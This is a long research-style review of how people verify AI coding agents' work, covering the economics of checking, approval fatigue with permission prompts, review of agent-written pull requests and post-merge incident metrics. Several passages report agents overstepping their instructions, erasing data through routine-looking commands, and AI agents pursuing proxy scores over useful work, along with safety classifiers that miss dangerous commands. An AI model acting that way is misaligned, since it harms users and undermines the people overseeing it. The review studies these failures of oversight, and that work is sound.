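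Better models make this harder. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a limit on how well we can measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Detecting a mismatch as large as the model's error rate, ε, takes roughly 1/ε cases with known answers, or about 200 when ε is 0.005. The theorem concerns stated confidence, not faults in code, but the same arithmetic applies, since 200 drafts at that rate contain one serious fault on average. Wang also shows that, in the worst case, neither the model's own signals nor another model's opinion can replace known answers. Asking an agent how sure it is may help a developer decide where to look, but it won't establish p.

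A check can therefore be worth making for what the team learns from it, a benefit that p × d × L leaves out. A team that skips every draft with a low expected loss will not notice if p rises, which could happen when the vendor updates the model or the agent starts working in unfamiliar code. The team would learn more about p from thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen drafts than from many months without complaints. When faults are rare, even these checks take a long time to give a useful estimate, and fault rates measured at other companies may not apply.

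### What better AI did to recruiters' effort

If people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort it takes, they should check less as AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, before coding agents came into wide use. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers.

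Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with one of three tools, and those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. They had 12 practice applications with feedback, followed by 32 that counted. That is more practice with feedback than most developers get. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The averages below adjust for differences between recruiters.

| AI assistance | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
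|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Almost always correct | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% tool, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The gap therefore arose because the weaker tool made people work longer. The two groups with AI did not differ detectably in their clicks on the applications, a second measure of effort.

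The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is thin. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker tool's advantage was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that the recruiters' interventions did more harm than good. Following the 85% tool without reading anything would have produced 85% correct decisions, about ten points more than the recruiters managed with it. Even recruiters with the almost perfect tool overrode it about 15% of the time, although their instructions put its accuracy above 99%. Collins also points out that the instructions described one tool as performing "very well" and the other "well", in addition to giving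 different accuracy figures, so it isn't clear which difference the recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result for time.

In Dell'Acqua's theory, people make an effort only when the AI leaves enough doubt to justify it, and effort always produces the right answer. The second assumption failed badly in his own experiment, where recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. It may hold better for a developer who knows the shop's voucher rules when the agent doesn't. The experiment is decent evidence that people put in less effort when they believe the AI is more reliable, but it doesn't give a software team a good reason to choose a worse model.

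### Verification as the scarce input

Some economists now treat the cost of checking as a limit on what whole economies can gain from AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

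The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether work is correct, which might be milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for an investment. A longer delay raises the cost of verification because the person who approved the work remains liable for any undetected error in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost by letting an expert foresee problems without waiting for them to appear, but experts also charge more. If doubling someone's experience triples their wage, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

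As AI improves, more tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of them anyway, because a firm bears only part of the loss when unverified work fails. Its customers bear the rest, which puts the firm in the same position as the developer with a small s. The researchers also predict a shortage of people able to check, because juniors have gained their experience from the routine work that AI is taking over. They warn that having AI check AI, though it looks cheap, mainly produces false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots.

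An essay called *Theory Slop* objects that this is inconsistent, because if AI becomes as capable as the paper assumes, nobody will need to verify its work and the bottleneck will disappear. The objection is persuasive for tasks with an agreed right answer, but less so for the shop's refunds, where even a very capable agent may not know what the shop wanted and someone still has to pay for a mistake.

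Verification itself could also become easy. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one researcher directed a small group of agents for five weeks to build a chain of software and hardware running from an application to a processor design. The agents had to supply mathematical proofs, and a small trusted program checked every one. The researcher concentrated on the design and the statements being proved, and no person reviewed the proofs. Checking a proof this way takes almost no effort, but a person still has to check the statement, because a program can be proved to follow the wrong voucher rule.

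Catalini and colleagues can accommodate this case because they reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as passing a test, as ordinary execution. What they still call human verification is therefore expensive partly by definition. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) offers a more useful distinction, arguing that agents have cut the cost of assembling work more than the cost of defending it, and that this should limit how far firms adopt agents. The limit should weaken as tools improve if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in them, but better tools may help much less when checking takes professional judgement or knowledge of the context.

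In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firm owners pay for verification to stop AI agents from pursuing a proxy score at the expense of useful work. With the amount of AI held fixed, owners can buy more verification than is best for society, unless their systems also create a risk that firms share. But society gains if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, because useful output stays about the same and the agents divert less effort to the proxy. A software team could make the same shift by paying for fewer drafts and spending the savings on reading them.

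## What repeated approval requests do to attention

Developers also make decisions while a coding agent is still working, before there is a draft to read. The agent may pause to send an approval request before it runs a command, changes a file or contacts an outside service. The request shows the action the agent is about to take, and the developer allows or refuses it.

In the refund example, the agent might ask to run the tests, install a library and reset the test database, all of which are routine. But if a settings file mistakenly contains the address of the live database, the reset will erase the shop's real orders, and the request will look the same as usual. The finished code will also look the same, so a colleague reviewing the pull request later could not catch the mistake either.

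Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four user instructions, each of which sets off around ten actions on average. If half of those actions need approval, the developer answers about 20 requests per session.

Each request may also give the developer little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks ordinary but lets the agent run whatever that file contains. In 31 of the 290 incident reports that paper examined, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on their files.

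### How developers say they respond

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. But a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

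Developers appear less selective about what they review closely in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, for which Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For connecting to the internet or outside tools, 36% often did so, and even for reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% did.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy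 users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

### Why rare dangers get through

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar approval requests. With each harmless request, the developer learns that reading it would have changed nothing and that approving it lets the work continue. The developer then reads all similar-looking requests less carefully, including a database reset with the wrong address.

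For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One checked a system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed faults that caused no visible failure, and remained confident while missing them. A dangerous request usually causes no visible failure until after the developer has approved it.

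Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport baggage screening, where weapons are very rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that was either common or rare. In such experiments, making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. People's ability to tell whether a target was present (sensitivity, d′) stayed about the same, but they became more inclined to answer "nothing there" (a shift in criterion, c). The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, since nearly every result confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A developer who approves a command and sees no harm gets similar feedback. The shift is probably smaller than reported, because the largest effects came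 from the smallest studies.

Inattention may matter more than a change of threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls and, after a quarter of the searches, asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Minds wandered more when the T was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. If developers are the same, many of those who approve a dangerous request have barely read it, rather than weighed it and let it pass. A team could check by asking people what a request was for just after they approve it.

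People refuse more requests when more of them deserve refusal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The requests were in plain language, so this rate can't be compared directly with results for developers reading commands.

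Cutting the number of requests didn't help by itself. Participants who first wrote their own standing rules saw only 10.9 requests on average, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, mostly because they approved it when asked. When an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, seven of those ten were overreach, and people still blocked only 53.9% of it. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, so Yan's experiment is weak evidence about fatigue over a long working day.

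### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

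A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users also refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous request will approve 96.9% of all requests, and one who catches only one in seven will approve 97.0%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean either that people read less or that the agent now proposes fewer actions they dislike.

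### An experiment with a planted command

Measuring attention requires a request whose right answer is known in advance. For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

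Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI check that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having them check its decisions would have added very little.

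Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could hasty testers reaching their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random. Either way, fatigue within the session can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts from earlier work. They also had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer on a real project, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

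A rough calculation suggests that the testers' threshold for refusing requests was a large part of the problem. If they refused harmless requests at the 3% rate of ordinary users, their ability to tell good from bad (d′) was about 0.8 and their bias toward accepting (c) was about 1.5, compared with 0.62 and 0.33 for the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' assertion experiment. The testers would then have been about as able to tell good from bad as the programmers but much more inclined to accept, as the research on rare targets would predict. With the same d′ and no bias, they would catch about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of harmless ones, which is too many for anyone to work that way for long.

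The comparison makes the classifier look better than it would against a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It said that people who carefully review every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier. The paid testers in the August test did poorly, but a developer with a few minutes to spare on a familiar project might do better, and the test didn't measure that.

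Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose between the two themselves and may have been doing different tasks, and because an AI model graded the harm.

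Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if the tool pauses less often for approval. It published these results while making the classifier the default on most individual and team plans, and in the same announcement it promoted a 25% rise in pull requests among business customers who use it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't make people behave safely. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. The surveys by Salerno and Wu and their colleagues support the broad finding that people approve many requests without reading them closely, but they can't confirm the 13.6% catch rate.

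### Why plans meet more resistance

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of single permission requests, so they don't automatically approve everything they are shown.

A plan is easier to judge because it explains in prose what the agent is going to do. It also arrives before the agent has done the work, when the approach is still easy to change. Plans also cover decisions that people tend to make themselves. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who rejects a plan may therefore just prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

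Approving a plan can't replace checking the steps, either. A plan to reset the test database before running the tests is sensible, but the danger in the refund example is the address the command uses, which the plan would probably not mention.

### From approving each step to watching

Experienced users often stop answering approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

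Experienced users who stop approving each step may simply be overseeing the agent less because they have grown tired of approving things. Anthropic favors another interpretation, that these users have changed how they oversee the agent and now watch it and step in when necessary. The rise in interruptions is consistent with this, as is the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

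But interruptions would probably rise even if people paid less attention overall. A user who approves each step can correct the agent at the next request, but one who no longer approves each step has to interrupt it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product required approvals by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing that setting to suit their preferences.

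People's reasons for interrupting suggest they watch mainly to keep the work on course. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

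Watching also works only if someone is looking at the right moment. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Such inattention matters little for most mistakes, because the developer can undo them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. If that rate held for coding sessions of 40 actions, more than a quarter of sessions would include at least one irreversible action. The 1,053 testers were all answering requests, so their results don't show how often someone who was only watching would have stopped the dangerous command in time.

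## How teams review pull requests written by agents

When a developer accepts an agent's draft and opens a pull request, a colleague has to find time to read it. A team with 30 hours a week for code review can spend half an hour on each of 60 pull requests. If coding agents raise the weekly number to 120 and the team can't find another 30 hours, it has to cut each review to 15 minutes, leave half the pull requests unread, let a queue grow, or hand some of the reviewing to AI.

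Suppose, as before, that 5% of changes contain a serious fault and that reviewers find half of the remaining faults with each hour of reading. The 120 pull requests then contain six serious faults. Reviewers find about 0.95 of them a week if they read every change for 15 minutes, and about 0.88 if they read half of the changes for 30 minutes. Either way, about five faults a week get through, compared with about two when there were 60 pull requests.

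Reading every change quickly finds fewer faults than reading half of them properly if a reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what a change is for. A 15-minute review then leaves five minutes to look for faults, and the team finds about 0.34 a week, compared with 0.62 if it reads half of the changes properly. If the team could also pick the riskier half, and that half contained five of the six faults, it would find about one a week. To do that, someone would have to judge each change's risk before reading the code.

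If a team received 120 pull requests a week and reviewed 60, its queue would grow by 60 a week. After four weeks, 240 would be waiting, and a new one would wait four weeks for review. By then, other people would probably have edited the same files, and the author would have to redo part of the work. AI review is cheap and quick, but someone has to check its comments, and it can change how carefully people read the code themselves.

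Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. There was no clear change in how often a pull request was merged before someone who wanted to review it could do so. Teams at this company seem to have cut the depth of review more than the number of reviews. However, only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

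### How many agent-written changes get a review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public GitHub projects and found no recorded review, by a person or an AI, for 61.4% of them. This figure has no human baseline, so the paper also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. The table shows each outcome as a share of all pull requests, calculated from the paper's counts.

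| Recorded review | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these repositories, agent-written changes went unreviewed slightly less often than human-written ones. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of each group (2,896 of 9,616 agent-written changes and 1,718 of 5,574 human-written ones). Among changes with a review, people reviewed a much smaller share of the agent-written ones without AI (8.1%) than of the human-written ones (25.2%).

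The 61.4% comes mostly from repositories outside this comparison, where 17,840 of 23,980 agent-written pull requests (74%) had no recorded review. The data don't show how those projects treat changes written by people. Some may belong to a single developer with no colleague to review the code.

Teams may have abandoned some of the unreviewed pull requests instead of merging them. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests. If 61.4% had no recorded review, the two groups must overlap, and projects merged at least 32.9% of these agent-written changes without a recorded review.

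A recorded review can be very shallow, so equal participation in reviews doesn't imply that people examined the code equally closely. Duma and colleagues count "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", as a human review comment. In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing style check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes.

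Conversely, a maintainer (someone who looks after a project) can read every line and merge without commenting. This leaves researchers nothing to count, so Duma and colleagues had to classify such changes as unreviewed. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of each change.

### Newer figures, and who counts as a reviewer

These pull requests date from 2025, and practice has changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% or so for human-written changes. The median time to merge agents' work also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

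A change counts as reviewed here even if its author was the only person in the discussion, so this may not be the return to normal it looks like. For agent-written changes, the author is the developer who ran the agent. Averaged across projects and over the whole period, 40.1% of agent-written changes and 21.5% of human-written ones had author-only reviews. Someone other than the author took part in only 25% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones.

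If the agent is the author, however, the developer who ran it counts as an independent reviewer. By that count, 66% of agent-written changes had one, well above the human figure. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The better reading for a team depends on which faults it is worried about. The developer who requested the refund feature can notice that the agent got the voucher rule wrong, but is unlikely to notice that the request itself left out vouchers.

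Projects also seem to choose which agent-written changes get human review. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without it, 41% of refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied only between 8% and 14%. Reviewing bug fixes more than tests is reasonable if a bad test does less damage. But reviewers often rely on tests when deciding how closely to read other code, so an unreviewed test can weaken later reviews.

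Agarwal and colleagues contrast the recovery in review with a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects now review more changes but each reviewer looks at them less closely. All these figures come from public repositories, and company telemetry on unreviewed merges may differ.

### How an AI reviewer directs attention

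An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on particular lines. It can find faults that people miss, but it is also a second source of automation bias. A person who wasn't swayed by the agent's confident summary may still look mainly at the lines the AI reviewer commented on, and take the lack of comments elsewhere as a sign that the code is fine.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied code review with 29 developers, nearly all of them professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from repeated code to faulty logic. They compared 24 reviews written from scratch with 24 that started from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4).

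ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. They reported more problems in total, 11.8 per review instead of 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They didn't save time or feel more confident.

The developers added only about eight percentage points to what ChatGPT had found. If they had searched as well as those working alone, and their misses had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, they would have found about half of the 58% of faults that ChatGPT missed, bringing the combined total to about 71%. The comparison is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and some faults are probably hard for everyone to find, but the shortfall is large. The developers' comments also clustered on the lines ChatGPT had picked out, while those working alone commented on more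 varied places.

One planted fault that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16). A developer who starts with ChatGPT's list may never reach that line, or may read it with less suspicion because the list doesn't mention it.

Current models would find more than 42% of these problems, so another 24 reviews from the experiment are more relevant now. For these, the researchers gave developers a list of every planted problem and presented it as AI-written. Developers kept nearly all of the comments, so their final reviews were much more complete. They still saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Better AI review may therefore help a team find more faults without saving much of the 30 hours it spends on review.

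Results from ordinary work are also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests took longer to close on average.

A first checker's silence is harder to study than its comments, because the researcher has to know what the checker missed. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) controlled the misses in *Lean back or lean in?*, where 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked after a robot had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly and missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

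Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time. The students working with the robot apparently looked at the same places less attentively, which a log of opened files or review time wouldn't show. The robot may still have improved the overall result, since it marked 95% of the defects by itself. As in Skitka's flight simulator, the harm occurred when the automation failed.

Reviewers may put in less effort as the first checker gets better. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a paper on pairs of human inspectors, notes that in earlier experiments people did not reduce their effort when their partner was moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. A team might therefore read code carefully while its AI reviewer is unreliable and stop once it becomes reliable.

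In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Those who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because heavy workloads lead people to adopt it.

### Why merge rates do not measure review quality

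*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied agent-written pull requests that had review comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9% of the 281 pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on. They merged 68.4% and abandoned 21.6% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The paper concludes that AI reviewers should support people, not replace them.

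That may be good advice, but a merge rate can't show whether it is. If 30 of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything has a merge rate of 100%. A reviewer who blocks 27 of the faulty changes and approves the rest has a rate of 73%, but so does one who blocks 27 good changes and approves every faulty one.

The changes people comment on are also probably different to begin with. An AI reviewer can comment automatically on every pull request, including ones no maintainer wants, while people choose where to spend their time. Nachuma and Zibran found that having any review was the strongest correlate of merging, and suggest that reviewers put effort into changes that already look viable.

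Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent-written pull requests and found a clear technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or changed the code. The code may already have been good, or reviewers may not have looked closely enough to object.

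Chowdhury and colleagues also blame noisy comments for the abandoned changes. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed, no more than 30% of the comments concerned matters such as crashes, security or design. But the researchers did not do the same count for merged pull requests, whose comments might be equally noisy. Measuring review quality requires either known faults, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, or records of which approved changes later went wrong.

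### What reviewers say about the work

In *3100 Opinions*, Agarwal and colleagues also tried to explain why review changes when agents write the code. They gathered 38,709 blog posts and Reddit threads, had an AI model label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and used those claims to build a theory of causes and effects. The theory organises what practitioners argue in public but doesn't test whether they are right. Some of the practitioners sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts.

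Many of these practitioners complain that the intent behind the code is lost. A reviewer normally checks code against what its author was trying to do, and can ask about anything odd. Agent-written code may have no author who made the choices, so the reviewer has to guess its purpose from the code itself. This takes longer and makes it easy to assume that someone wanted whatever the code does.

One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study keeps asking pull request authors "do we mean to do that?" about additions that agents have made, and often hears that they didn't. Another used to read less closely when a colleague had a good record, but now reviews every change as closely as an intern's because the colleague may not have read it. Reviewers can therefore no longer rely on a colleague's record to decide how closely to read.

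The survey partly supports this account. Of the respondents, 49% said authors who couldn't explain a change had become more common, and 26% said they had become less common. But 47% said pull request descriptions that lacked needed context had become less common, and only 20% said they had become more common. Agents seem to have improved the written explanations while making authors less able to answer questions. A reviewer who relies on the description is then checking AI-written code against an AI-written explanation.

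Fatigue is another frequent complaint. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who felt "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code". In the survey, 56% found review more draining than before and 24% disagreed. The number of changes may be part of the cause, but practitioners also say that reading code is unpleasant in itself when they can't recover the reasoning behind it.

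Reviewers also lose motivation. Besides catching bugs, review used to teach junior developers and keep colleagues informed about each other's work. Now 62% of respondents say their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring, and one interviewee described being "a pass through" to the author's AI model. Reviewers have less reason to write a careful comment if the author will paste it into an agent without reading it.

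According to the theory, these effects reinforce each other. Tired reviewers skim, so they learn less about the code, and the next review becomes harder and less rewarding. The theory is plausible, but testing it would mean following the same reviewers for months and measuring how many known faults they catch.

### When everyone relies on someone else's check

A review can also fail when each participant has a fairly good reason to do less. The engineer submitting the refund change may look it over only quickly because a colleague and an AI reviewer will both examine it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees often sees authors send out whatever the agent produced and expect others to be "the checks and balances". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also raises the concern that AI-written contributions shift uncertainty to human reviewers.

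The AI reviewer compares the code with the description and finds that they match. If its instructions tell it to treat the description as correct, it doesn't question the voucher rule. The approver then sees that the author has dealt with every AI comment and that the tests pass, and reads only the overall design. The pull request now shows an author, an AI review and a human approval, though nobody has checked the voucher rule against what the shop wanted.

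Adding a checker can let more faults through if the other checkers become less careful. Suppose the author and the approver each catch half of the faults that reach them, so that 25% get through. An AI reviewer that also catches half would cut this to 12.5% if the two people carried on as before. But if both relaxed and caught only 20%, 32% of faults would get through, more than without the AI. In this example, the AI reviewer helps only if each person still catches more than about 29%. These figures assume that the checkers' misses are unrelated, and if they tend to miss the same faults, more will get through.

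Social psychologists call a related problem the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when a task belongs to a group than when it belongs to them alone. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a randomised experiment on this effect with 12,500 authors at Meta, where authors could send a change to a team without naming a reviewer. When an author named only a team, Meta's software picked one suitable person from it, and changes then spent 11.6% less time in review.

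The experiment predates coding agents and shows that shared responsibility delays review even when everyone involved is human. It did not measure how many faults reviewers found. There was no detectable difference in the time reviewers spent looking at each change, so naming a person seems to have made someone start sooner but not read for longer.

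## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

A careless review doesn't always cause harm, because most changes contain no serious fault, later tests catch some of the faults that reviewers miss, and a team can often undo a bad release within minutes. To measure the harm that does occur, researchers have to follow changes after the merge, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

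### Ways to count harm

Suppose reviewers miss the voucher error in the refund feature. The team might later revert the change, restoring the earlier code, or keep the feature and merge a follow-up fix for the error. If the error stopped refunds across the whole shop, the team would record an incident, a production failure that disrupts users and needs an urgent response. If nobody noticed the error, it would not appear in counts of reverts, follow-up fixes or incidents.

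| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that the team later undoes | Leaves out faults that the team repairs in place |
| Follow-up fix rate | Share of merged changes that a later change repairs | Can rise because repairs have become cheap |
| Churn | How much code the team deletes or edits again | Includes useful clean-up of old code |
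| Bugs per change | Reported bugs divided by merged changes | Ignores the size of each change |
| Incidents per change | Incidents divided by merged changes | Includes incidents that no recent change caused |
| Total incidents | All incidents in a period | Rises with the number of changes, even if each is as safe as before |

Incidents per change can fall while total incidents rise. If a team merges 200 changes a month and 2% cause an incident, it has four incidents a month. If coding agents raise the number of changes to 500 and cut the rate to 1.2%, it has six. Each change is 40% less likely to cause an incident, but the on-call engineers handle 50% more incidents. The rate is more useful for judging whether AI drafts are riskier than human ones, though the total better reflects what users experience.

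Monthly merged changes at Spotify more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, writes that the pace of change has tested Spotify's quality and reliability, and that "AI slop" is not among the causes. Singer is describing his own company's code, but the volume of changes alone could strain reliability. If the risk per change stayed the same, doubling the number of changes would double the incidents.

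### Faros's data on 22,000 developers

The most widely quoted figures come from Faros, a company that collects data from its customers' code repositories, task trackers and incident systems. For *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), Faros used two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters when the fewest developers used AI tools with the two when the most did. Faros gave newer figures, from the latest 12 months, in *The AI code quality mirage* (2026).

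| Change as AI use rose | First report | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |

In the first report, the median time a pull request spent in review also rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its earlier length. This is elapsed time, including hours when nobody was reading. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, which suggests that queues account for at least some of the increase. The figures for unreviewed merges are relative increases, so a team that used to merge 10% of its pull requests without review would merge about 13% that way after a 31.3% rise and about 18% after a 76.3% rise.

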